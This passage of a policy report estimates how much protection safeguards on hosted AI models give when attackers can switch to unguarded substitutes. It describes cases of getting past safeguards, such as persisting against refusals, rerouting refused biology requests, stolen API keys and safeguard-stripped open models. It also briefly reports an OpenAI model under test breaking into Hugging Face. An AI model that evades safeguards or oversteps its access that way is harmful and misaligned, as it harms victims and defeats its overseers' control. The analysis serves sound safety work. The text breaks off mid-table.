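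Cisco Talos describes a Spanish-speaking attacker who was looking for weaknesses in apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to one without safeguards, which did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent then copied at least one app's database, with records of over 1,300 users. A refusal, a switch and a completed attack rarely appear in the same set of records, and one case isn't enough to tell how common such switches are.

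Walton and ReliaQuest may both be right. A criminal can recommend open models on a forum for their privacy and still use a hosted model for most of the work because it is better. Refusals had also become a nuisance for the forum users ReliaQuest quotes, while many of the attackers in the Talos logs got what they wanted.

### Services sold as alternatives

On 24 August, a seller on the forum Exploit advertised Luciferus, the subscription service without safeguards that Sophos found. Markovic reports that the seller offered it for $35 to $75 a month as an alternative to tricking ChatGPT or Claude, although the service's website listed lower prices. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not verify this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model family. The cheapest tier supplied code when Sophos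 asked for simple malware, but the researchers didn't run it. The seller evidently expects to find customers, but the advertisement doesn't show that many people have subscribed.

Other services run on the hosted models they claim to replace. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, which its sellers advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards the operators had evaded. These included Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Xanthorox's customers might not have realized that their requests still went to the big providers. Stronger safeguards on the hosted models would still help against such services.

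*Dark AI*, by the security company BI.ZONE, finds that 22% of the forum posts it studied were about models without safeguards. About 70% of these products were open models trained further to produce malicious content, and about 30% were altered versions of public models. If those shares are typical, most products in this market are built on open-weight models. The shares don't measure use, however, and one popular service could have more users than all the others together. Rapid7 (2026) also finds that most criminal AI services repackage existing commercial or open-weight models.

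When BI.ZONE tested the most popular of these models, none produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound structure but broken parts, and the worst didn't run. BI.ZONE concluded that the models could save an experienced attacker time but couldn't make up for a lack of skill. Newer open models may have changed this.

### Why some attackers stay with guarded models

Hosted models usually give better answers, and ReliaQuest found that criminals still want them for demanding work and research. After breaking into an AI company's testing system, one Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 more AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic reports that every attempt failed.

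Hosted models are also convenient because the provider owns and runs the hardware. An attacker with a stolen account doesn't pay for the service. Anthropic describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only API keys (the codes that give a program access to a paid account) stolen from other customers. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack further targets. The provider's records then link the activity to the key's owner, so the attacker gets the quality of a hosted model with some of the anonymity of one run at home.

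Some criminals want the versions that providers reserve for vetted security professionals. ReliaQuest found a seller who offered such accounts at $140, then raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for one. ReliaQuest couldn't fully verify these offers, and some may be scams aimed at other criminals. Subscriptions to a copy of WormGPT, an early criminal chatbot, cost $15 to $50 a month. If buyers really pay several hundred dollars for a vetted account when a service without safeguards costs $50 a month or less, they must consider the available substitutes much worse.

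Resold and stolen accounts weaken identity checks, but the provider still has some chance of catching attackers who use them instead of an open model. ReliaQuest thinks refusals are useful even when imperfect, because they push some attackers towards weaker and less reliable models.

### Requests that move after a refusal or a ban

The clearest evidence of deliberate switching between models comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to answer sensitive requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.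 The developers later tested their software to make sure such requests went to more permissive models and never reached Claude.

Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm, and the same research could help develop a vaccine. The case still shows how easy switching models can become. Once the developers had set up the rerouting, the scientists didn't have to find a second model or even know that Claude would have refused.

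A researcher working on bird flu used only older, weaker Claude models because Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than its best models could have given. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because the safeguard moved the researcher to a worse tool that Anthropic could still monitor.

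Attackers who build a system with a hosted model and run it on an open one can keep using it after the provider bans them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that covered about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's closure of the account stopped further design work but not the surveillance.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

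People who make sexual images of children with AI seem to rely more on open generators than hackers do on open language models. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, published a study of one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. The IWF warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where no provider could detect them.

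The study covered only one forum, and it would miss anyone who misused a hosted app in private and never posted the result. In January 2026 the IWF reported criminal images of girls that forum users claimed to have made with a mainstream hosted service. Offenders who lack the skill or equipment to run a generator themselves can use a hosted service instead if its safeguards are weak.

### Terrorism

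For terrorism, there is more evidence about what models will do than about which tools terrorists choose. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, piloted a benchmark that graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight and four closed models. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. Each prompt was a single written request with no follow-up.

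The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and around a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would find. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. An open-weight model that still has its original safeguards can therefore refuse as reliably as a hosted one. Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the tested models and published the altered copies, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

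Someone whom Claude refuses could therefore find a model that complies, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether terrorists look for one. Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of real incidents. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of the attackers might have managed without AI. Cases also tend to become public through arrests and trials, months or years after the events, so the list is weak evidence of which tools terrorists are choosing now.

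### Who is missing from the evidence

All of this evidence suffers from selection bias, meaning that the attackers whom researchers can observe differ from those they can't.

| Evidence | Attackers it includes | Attackers it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reports | Customers whom the provider caught | Those who left, never joined or went unnoticed |
| Logs recovered from attackers | Careless users of programs that keep records | Careful attackers, and many who run their own model |
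| Forum studies | People who discuss, buy or sell tools | People who work alone, and attacks that nobody mentions |
| Download counts | Anyone who downloads a model, for any purpose | People who rent access or get a copy from someone else |
| Criminal cases | People whom the police identified | Recent and unsolved cases |

Provider reports have the most serious bias for anyone studying substitution. If a provider bans 100 fraudsters in one quarter and 60 in the next, its own records look the same whether it deterred 40, lost 40 to a competitor, or became worse at detecting them.

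The Talos logs come from the attackers themselves, but they can still misrepresent how many attackers use each kind of tool. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 attackers use hosted models and 600 run their own, and that researchers recover logs from 20% of the first group but only 5% of the second, whose software may keep fewer records. The sample would contain 80 hosted users and 30 others, so hosted models would make up 73% of it, although only 40% of the attackers used them. Talos gives no recovery rates, so the size and even the direction of this effect in its sample are uncertain.

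Forum studies count discussion and sales. Sophos did not validate sellers' claims in its survey of underground advertisements. Forum studies may also miss the people who switch tools most successfully. The security company Flashpoint collected more than 22 million illicit posts about AI in the first half of 2026, and its analysts see more criminals running open tools on their own machines, with less need for underground networks. If they are right, a move to open models could reduce the number of posts about those models.

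In July 2026 the security company ThreatDown found over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose publishers advertised them as free of safeguards. They had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of roughly 3,700 each. Substitutes for safeguarded models are therefore easy to get, but we can't tell from downloads how many criminals got one, because researchers, hobbyists and people who write adult fiction also download such models, and one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

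Attackers can honestly tell researchers the wrong model name, because a service can secretly send their requests to a different model. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to another model. It also accuses Moonshot AI of forwarding almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi.

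### Data that would reveal switching

To measure switching, researchers would have to follow the same attackers across services before and after a ban or new restriction. Providers already do this occasionally. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on its platform, and Anthropic then found and removed an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya. Such tips help stop an operation, but they depend on somebody happening to notice a connection. Nobody appears to have published a rate, such as the share of banned attackers who turn up on another model within six months. The closest data are OpenRouter's figures from the suspension of Fable, but these show companies' shares of traffic from all customers, most of them presumably honest, and don't track individuals.

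A study would also need to estimate how many switchers it had missed. Suppose investigators follow 100 banned operations for six months. They find 20 back with the same provider, 15 with another provider and five running their own model, and lose track of 60. Some of those 60 may have given up, and others may be running their own models undetected. If investigators detect one in ten attackers who run their own model, the five they found represent about 50, and only 15 operations gave up. If they detect one in four, the five represent about 20, and 45 gave up. The estimate depends heavily on this detection rate, which is hard to measure because attackers who run their own models have no provider to report them.

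Researchers could avoid part of this problem by tracking an operation's output instead of its tools. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles before Anthropic banned the agency. Anyone could count the new articles on those sites each week. If new articles stopped appearing after the ban and did not resume, the ban probably worked. If publication soon recovered, the agency had found another writer, human or AI. Comparing these sites with similar networks that no provider had banned would help separate the effect of the ban from ordinary changes, such as the end of an election campaign.

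This method works well for fake news sites, scam shops and dating apps, which have to stay visible to reach their victims. It works less well for hackers, who can change every address they use, and hardly at all for someone who makes illegal images at home. For those harms, the police would have to record which model a suspect used and whether another model had refused first. Examiners could look for evidence of both on seized computers. If police forces recorded this in the same way, researchers could count how many offenders had switched models after a refusal.

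## Estimating a safeguard's protection before it is adopted

A provider has to decide whether to adopt a safeguard before anyone can count the attackers it drives to other tools. The provider therefore has to estimate the safeguard's marginal protection, meaning the harm it prevents once attackers have made their best response to it. A laboratory test in which a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests does not measure marginal protection, because the result describes only the attackers who keep using the filtered model.

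The calculation needs five numbers for each group of attackers. Let n be the number of attempts the group makes, p its chance of success with the covered tool when that tool has no safeguard, and b the share of those successes that the safeguard blocks. Let s be the share of the group that switches to a substitute, and e the substitute's effectiveness compared with the unguarded covered tool, so that e = 0.7 means 70% as many successes. The number of attacks that still succeed is

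n·p·[s·e + (1 − s)·(1 − b)]

The first term in the brackets counts attackers who switch, and the second counts those who stay. Without the safeguard, n·p attacks would succeed. The marginal protection is the difference between the number of attacks that would succeed without the safeguard and the number that would succeed with it, added up over all groups.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering a filter to stop its hosted model from helping people break into business networks. The company expects 100 attempts a year. The figures in this example are invented.

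The company first divides the attackers into groups, since they differ in skill and choice of tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, distinguishes four groups. Ordinary users rely on tools made by others, skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams can rebuild much of the system around the model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a model developer's. The example merges the last two groups and has 70 attempts by casual attackers, 25 by skilled ones and five by well-resourced ones.

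A label such as "skilled" is too vague to test. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by their technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A company might define its skilled attacker as one person with two years' IT experience, a good graphics card, $5,000 and three months to spend. Zhang wants developers to fix these profiles before testing, as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a company whose filter did badly against one kind of attacker could decide afterwards that it was concerned about a different kind.

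Next, the company lists the substitutes within each group's reach, which may include other companies' hosted models, open-weight models, criminal subscription services and older methods that don't use AI. The company should also test them, because a model that seems adequate may fail at the task. But a company that tries five substitutes and finds them all useless may still have missed one that works. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who made a similar point when he told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

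The company then estimates that casual attackers would succeed with the unguarded model 5% of the time, skilled attackers 30% and well-resourced attackers 60%. It expects the best substitute to be 50% as effective as that model for casual attackers, 70% for skilled ones and 95% for well-resourced ones, since a well-resourced group can make up for most of a weaker model's faults.

The share who switch is the hardest number to estimate. The company can base its estimate on what banned users did in the past, older studies of displacement and how much each group stands to gain from an attack. Here it estimates 20%, 80% and 100%.

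| | Casual | Skilled | Well resourced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| Chance of success without the filter | 5% | 30% | 60% | |
| Successes without the filter | 3.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Successes with the filter if nobody switches | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Share who switch | 20% | 80% | 100% | |
| Substitute's relative effectiveness | 50% | 70% | 95% | |
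| Successes by attackers who switch | 0.35 | 4.20 | 2.85 | 7.40 |
| Successes by attackers who stay | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Successes with the filter after switching | 0.63 | 4.35 | 2.85 | 7.83 |

A filter that blocks 90% of attacks in the laboratory therefore reduces successful attacks by 44%, from 14 to 7.83. The reduction is 82% for casual attackers, 42% for skilled ones and 5% for well-resourced ones. The overall figure is close to the reduction for skilled attackers, but it understates the reduction for casual attackers and overstates it for well-resourced ones.

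The estimate so far applies to the first day. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking skills of hosted ones after about four to seven months, so the company also has to estimate how the substitute will improve. Once the substitute is as good as the covered tool was at the start, 10.13 attacks succeed and the reduction is 28%. If the substitute improves steadily until it reaches that point after six months, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year, about 9.6 attacks succeed in the first year, a reduction of 32%. If the company replaces its model with a stronger one, it needs a new estimate, because the new model can do more damage and the old substitute is again some way behind.

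Giving a single figure would overstate the company's confidence. Suppose it thinks that, at best, 10% of casual attackers and 60% of skilled attackers will switch to a substitute, which is 30% as effective for casual attackers, 50% for skilled attackers and 90% for well-resourced attackers. At worst, it expects 40% and 95% to switch, and the substitute to be 80%, 90% and 100% as effective. All the well-resourced attackers switch in both cases. The reduction is 60% in the best case and 23% in the worst. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true figure probably lies well inside that range, and the whole range is far from both zero and 90%.

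Finally, the company sets a date to check its estimate. With a lag of only a few months, most of the change would happen before an annual review, so a review every three months seems more sensible. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest a model after any material change to its training, tools or form of release. For a tool-dependent safeguard, a major release by another developer is an equally good reason to retest.

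### Which estimates matter most

The next table changes one estimate at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Attacks that succeed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.83 | 44% |
| The filter blocks 99%, not 90% | 7.44 | 47% |
| The filter blocks 70% | 8.69 | 38% |
| 40% of skilled attackers switch, not 80% | 6.03 | 57% |
| All skilled attackers switch | 8.73 | 38% |
| The substitute is 50% as effective for skilled attackers, not 70% | 6.63 | 53% |
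| It is 90% as effective for them | 9.03 | 36% |
| 60% of casual attackers switch, not 20% | 8.39 | 40% |

Making the filter ten times as hard to get past prevents only 0.39 more attacks. Even a perfect filter would leave 7.40 attacks, all by people who no longer use the model. A one-point change in the blocking rate matters about as much as a one-point change in the share of skilled attackers who switch. But the company can raise the blocking rate by only ten more points and can measure it fairly well, while its guess at the share who switch could easily be wrong by 20 points or more. If the company has money for one more study, it should study what skilled attackers do after a refusal.

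Changing one number at a time also hides how one group's actions can affect another. If a professional team publishes an open-weight model without its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues warn, and 60% of casual attackers switch to it because it is now 70% as effective for them, successful attacks rise to 8.81 and the reduction falls to 37%, even though the casual attackers have not become more skilled.

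The mix of attackers affects the result as much as any of these changes. If 90 attempts are casual, nine are skilled and one is well resourced, the same filter reduces successful attacks by 62%. If the numbers are 40, 45 and 15, the reduction is 32%. The filter still prevents more attacks in the second case (7.8, compared with 4.9 in the first), because skilled and well-resourced attackers succeed more often without it.

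The number of successful attacks is also an imperfect measure of harm. If each success by a well-resourced group does ten times as much damage as any other, the filter in the original example prevents only 18% of the damage. Estimates for rare catastrophes need even more stages. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model that starts with the number of people who have the resources and intent to attack, then covers their chances of technical and operational success, the likelihood of an epidemic and the number of deaths. Its evidence includes past cases, comparisons with other fields, a survey of forecasters and interviews with biologists. Such a model could represent a safeguard as a change to one of the success rates, but the estimate would still need to account for attackers switching tools.

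### What existing methods measure

Several existing methods of assessing misuse risk can each supply part of this calculation. The closest in approach is a framework for judging the release of open models, from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It is used to assess how much risk open models add to what closed models and older technology already pose. The analysis covers, in order, the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against it, and the uncertainties and assumptions.

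Kapoor and colleagues applied these six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They also made two preliminary assessments. They considered the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They considered the marginal risk substantial for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models let non-experts do what had previously taken skill. The first assessment reflected the evidence in early 2024, when they knew of no case of attackers successfully using open models to find software flaws. By September 2026, anyone could download a model that turns known browser flaws into working attacks.

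The framework is still useful for choosing a baseline. In its second step, the company in the worked example would ask how many skilled attackers could break into a network without any AI. If a third of the successful attacks would happen without AI, no filter on any model can prevent them. But the framework has no step for estimating which attackers will switch tools, and Kapoor and colleagues note that it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks or account for dangers nobody has thought of.

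OpenAI made an unusually thorough comparison of gpt-oss with other models before releasing its weights in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, then compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3.

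The retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and worse on the others. In outside biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. It did worse than o3 on hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

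The comparison was slightly uneven because the rival open models didn't get the same extra training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This error makes a decision about releasing gpt-oss more cautious, since the new model looks more dangerous than its rivals. But in estimating the protection from a safeguard on a hosted model, the same error makes the substitutes look weaker than they are, so e is too low and the safeguard appears to prevent more than it does.

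The research group FAR.AI has published software that measures how much of an open-weight model's apparent safety would disappear if its safeguards were removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a model's accuracy on questions related to dangerous knowledge by the share of harmful requests it agrees to answer. A model with 85% accuracy that complies with 4% of requests scores 0.03. Without its safeguards, it might comply with 95% and score 0.81. The difference, 0.78, is the safety gap. A small model with 55% accuracy would have a gap of 0.50 at the same compliance rates.

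In tests on the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 model families, the gap grew with model size. Removing the safeguards barely changed what the models knew, which suggests that their training had mainly taught them to refuse requests. Dombrowski and colleagues call their score a proxy because the accuracy questions are harmless and multiple-choice, and a model might do worse on a real dangerous task. The gap concerns people who alter a model, not people who switch to another one. The score after removal is still useful to a hosted provider, which has to compare its own model with substitutes that include the altered copy.

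A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch one for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The developer hires testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they need. It then converts that time into an estimate of harm:

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

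Here a is the number of attempts a year, D the damage from a successful one, p(t) the chance of success for an attacker who spends time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates the risk R for a world without its assistant and again for one with the guarded assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. The safeguards reduce that added risk by slowing attackers down until some give up.

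Suppose an attack requires 100 answers from a model and the attacker can use five a day. Without safeguards, the attack would take 20 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 30 days, the total is 50, and an attacker willing to spend only 35 days gives up. But if the attack would take 30 days with an unguarded substitute, this attacker can switch to it, and the safeguard only delays them by ten days.

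Clymer and colleagues don't account for attackers switching to other tools. They assume that novices make the same requests of the guarded assistant as they would of an unguarded one, in the same order, and only take longer. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say that developers should choose conservative values. Leaving out substitutes may well be conservative for their purpose, because the developer then takes responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway, but it isn't conservative for estimating how much harm the safeguards prevent. A developer could adapt the method by letting its testers use any tool and recording the fastest route.

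Trials with volunteers measure more directly how much a model helps people. Researchers give a model to one group but not another and compare the results. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues. Both found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. The studies tested the models of that time and measured the effect of having a model, not which model people would choose after a refusal.

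To measure a safeguard's protection, researchers would have to add a test group that may use any tools it can find. Suppose that 30% of people succeed at a harmless stand-in for an attack with an unguarded model, 12% with only the guarded model, and 24% with the guarded model and any others they choose. The usual comparison, between the first two groups, would show a reduction of 18 percentage points, but the reduction is only six when people can choose other models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point reduction at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about 850 people in each group, compared with about 75 for the 18-point reduction. Even this design could underestimate how often attackers would switch models, because volunteers lack a criminal's motives and may give up sooner.

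### The dispute over the baseline

All these comparisons depend on what the evaluator treats as already available. Many developers and researchers compare a new model with those already public, but this baseline changes with every release, so small increases in risk can add up.

Suppose a rule allows the release of any model that raises the expected number of successful attacks by no more than 5% over what existing tools permit. Fifteen releases in a row could each comply and together more than double the expected number of successful attacks (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08).

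The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likens this to a frog in slowly heated water. It recommends that companies or regulators first set a tolerable level of risk and then judge marginal increases against it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is harsher about developers who compare each open-weight release with their own previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". It objects partly because a provider can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights.

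Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI accept part of the criticism. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because capabilities could reach a dangerous level over a series of releases without any clear jump. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss against a "moving target", by internal standards and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

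If existing models already exceed a fixed limit, a developer that holds back an equivalent model gives up the benefits of releasing it but hardly changes the total risk. The limit can also become too strict as better defences make a given capability less dangerous. The 2025 report notes that stronger societal resilience could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A limit on expected harm, unlike one on test scores, would allow for this.

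The comparison with existing tools estimates what one decision would change, which the decision-maker needs to know. The comparison with a fixed level estimates whether the total risk has become intolerable. If it has, the remedy may have to come from governments or defenders rather than from the next developer.

Tse and colleagues try to combine the two. They keep fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated trend calls for a different threshold, and scale the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model well below that level would need only light checks. But that level rises as closed models improve, so an open model well below it in 2027 may be more dangerous than any model of 2025. Developers would find that such a model crosses a red line only if they test for it even when the model is well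 below the best closed ones. Z.ai also releases open-weight models itself and would benefit from lighter checks on them.

Both approaches are difficult in practice because, as Zhang notes, comparisons of marginal risk need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. If one company compares its model with a web search, another with last year's open models and a third with its own previous release, a "small" increase in risk means something different each time. Companies would have to publish which tools they compared, and when, before anyone could add the increases up.

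### Relaxing a safeguard because a rival has none

The moving baseline can weaken existing safeguards as well as permit new releases. In its April 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, which governs its handling of severe risks, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm rigorously that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause attracted criticism.

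The worked example shows why the third condition matters. If attackers have no adequate substitute, the filter prevents 12.6 of the 14 successful attacks. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without a filter, and attackers switch at the rates assumed above, 10.13 attacks succeed and the first company's filter prevents only 3.87, less than a third as many as before. But if the company responds by removing the filter, successful attacks rise from 10.13 to 14, and it would be hard to describe that 38% increase as not meaningful.

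A partial relaxation is easier to defend. If the company lets its blocking rate fall from 90% to 70%, successful attacks rise from 10.13 to 10.99, or by about 8%, and it might refuse far fewer honest customers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm per attack. For the severe risks that the framework covers, even one more successful attack could outweigh a large gain in convenience. If several developers have clauses that allow this, one careless release could also lead each of them to relax its safeguards in turn, using the previous relaxation as justification.

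In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), by 18 August the company was rewriting it, after one unreleased model had breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. The 2025 wording may have changed. A stricter version could require the company to publish its estimate of marginal protection before and after any adjustment, so that outsiders could dispute it.

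### Predictions that can be scored

An estimate made before a safeguard is adopted is a forecast, and its author can make it specific enough to be proved wrong. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, takes this approach to a much larger question. It considers how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack by cyber, biological or chemical means may occur. If one occurs, readers can check the predictions against the facts, which they couldn't do with a general warning that AI makes terrorism easier.

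Nobody can fully score predictions about the first major attack until it happens, which is a drawback for a company that needs to correct its estimates soon. Questions with a deadline produce feedback sooner. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public estimated, among other things, future financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The organisers can check these answers against published figures and events. But total cybercrime losses depend on far more than any one safeguard, so a company also needs predictions about the inputs to its own estimates.

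On the day it adopts its filter, the company in the worked example could write down a 70% chance that an open-weight model will match its own on a named hacking test within six months. The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a matching model appears in time, the company scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If none appears, it scores 0.49. A company that averages more than 0.25 over many forecasts would have done better by saying 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

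The company could make a similar prediction about switching, for example that investigators will find at least half of the skilled operations it bans using another model within six months. This is harder to score because investigators will lose track of some operations, so the company should say in advance how it will count those. If the evidence at the first review suggests that 90% of skilled attackers switched rather than 80%, the estimated reduction falls from 44% to 41%. That change alone would hardly justify dropping the filter. If a new open-weight model also proved as effective as the company's own for all three groups, the reduction would fall to about 23%, and the company would have a much stronger reason to look for a safeguard at a point the attackers can't avoid.

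## Does the existence of substitutes make these safeguards pointless?

If attackers can download a capable model that never refuses, a hosted model's safeguards may seem to inconvenience only honest customers. The full argument has five premises:

1. An unguarded substitute exists.
2. It is good enough for the harm in question.
3. The attackers who matter will find it and use it.
4. Switching costs them little.
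5. The safeguard has no other benefit.

If all five are true, the safeguard isn't worth even a modest cost.

Uren comes closest to arguing that substitutes make these safeguards pointless. He wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone has a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer, and he calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue more cautiously that restricting access gains a few months at most, so governments should concentrate on making society harder to harm. The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks trying to restrict a capability indefinitely would be ineffective and invasive (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). But Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restrictions may help in the short run, and Toner favours some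 delay, so none of those three would call every safeguard pointless.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true for much misuse. The non-profit SaferAI gave Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could serve research or harm. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. But the premise is false for a new capability until a developer publishes a model that has it. For example, attackers waited more than four months for an open model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking browsers.

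The second premise fails if a substitute exists but is too weak. Uren describes a man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. Uren thinks the man could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine, so the premise probably holds for that kind of routine hacking. For browser exploits, it failed with Kimi K3 in July but looked much stronger once GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a judgement about it can go out of date in weeks.

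The same hacker is a poor example for Uren on the third premise, because he stayed with hosted models. The models flagged only ten of his requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past those refusals too. He had little reason to switch, and nobody knows what he would have done if the models had refused consistently. Other attackers do use substitutes. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Which attackers "matter" also depends on the harm. A single capable group could start a pandemic, while most of the damage from fake sexual images of classmates may come from people with no technical skill.

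The attacker in Cisco's logs switched easily, giving up on a model that kept refusing and quickly finishing the job with another. Switching is not always that easy, even when alternatives are on sale. In November 2025 an international police operation closed Rhadamanthys, a service that supplied criminals with password-stealing software. Its customers could choose from newer services, but the security company Proofpoint found that they still had to put time and effort into rebuilding their attacks. Rhadamanthys had gained customers when the police closed its rivals, and some other services that the police disrupted were back within three to six months. Uren compares these police disruptions to mowing a lawn. His comparison fits account bans on hosted models fairly well, and it counts against his view that the battle isn't worth fighting.

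The last premise held in July, when an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Refusals on public models did nothing to stop the break-in, and they hindered the victim's investigation. In other cases, a safeguard can be useful even when any determined person could remove it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that filters shipped with an open-weight model still reduce accidental harm, stop some unsophisticated users, and give other developers something to build into their products.

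The argument holds only if all its premises are true together, so it is weaker than each premise looks on its own. Suppose each of the first four premises is true for 80% of would-be attackers. If the four are independent, all of them are true for only 41% (0.8⁴). In reality they are correlated, since a person who can find a good substitute can usually also install it. But even if the same 80% of attackers satisfied all four, a safeguard that worked on the covered tool would still stop the other 20%.

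Safeguards also differ in how much they burden legitimate users. Almost no legitimate user needs a sexual image of a child, so a hosted image generator should refuse to make one even if nearly every offender uses another tool. But a filter that blocks requests to find flaws in code has to prevent much more harm to be worthwhile, because many legitimate programmers need that help.

The table applies the premises to five combinations of harm and attacker. The entries are judgements, and some could change with the next open-weight release.

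| Harm and attacker | Adequate unguarded substitute? | Would this attacker switch? | What a safeguard on hosted models gains |
|---|---|---|---|
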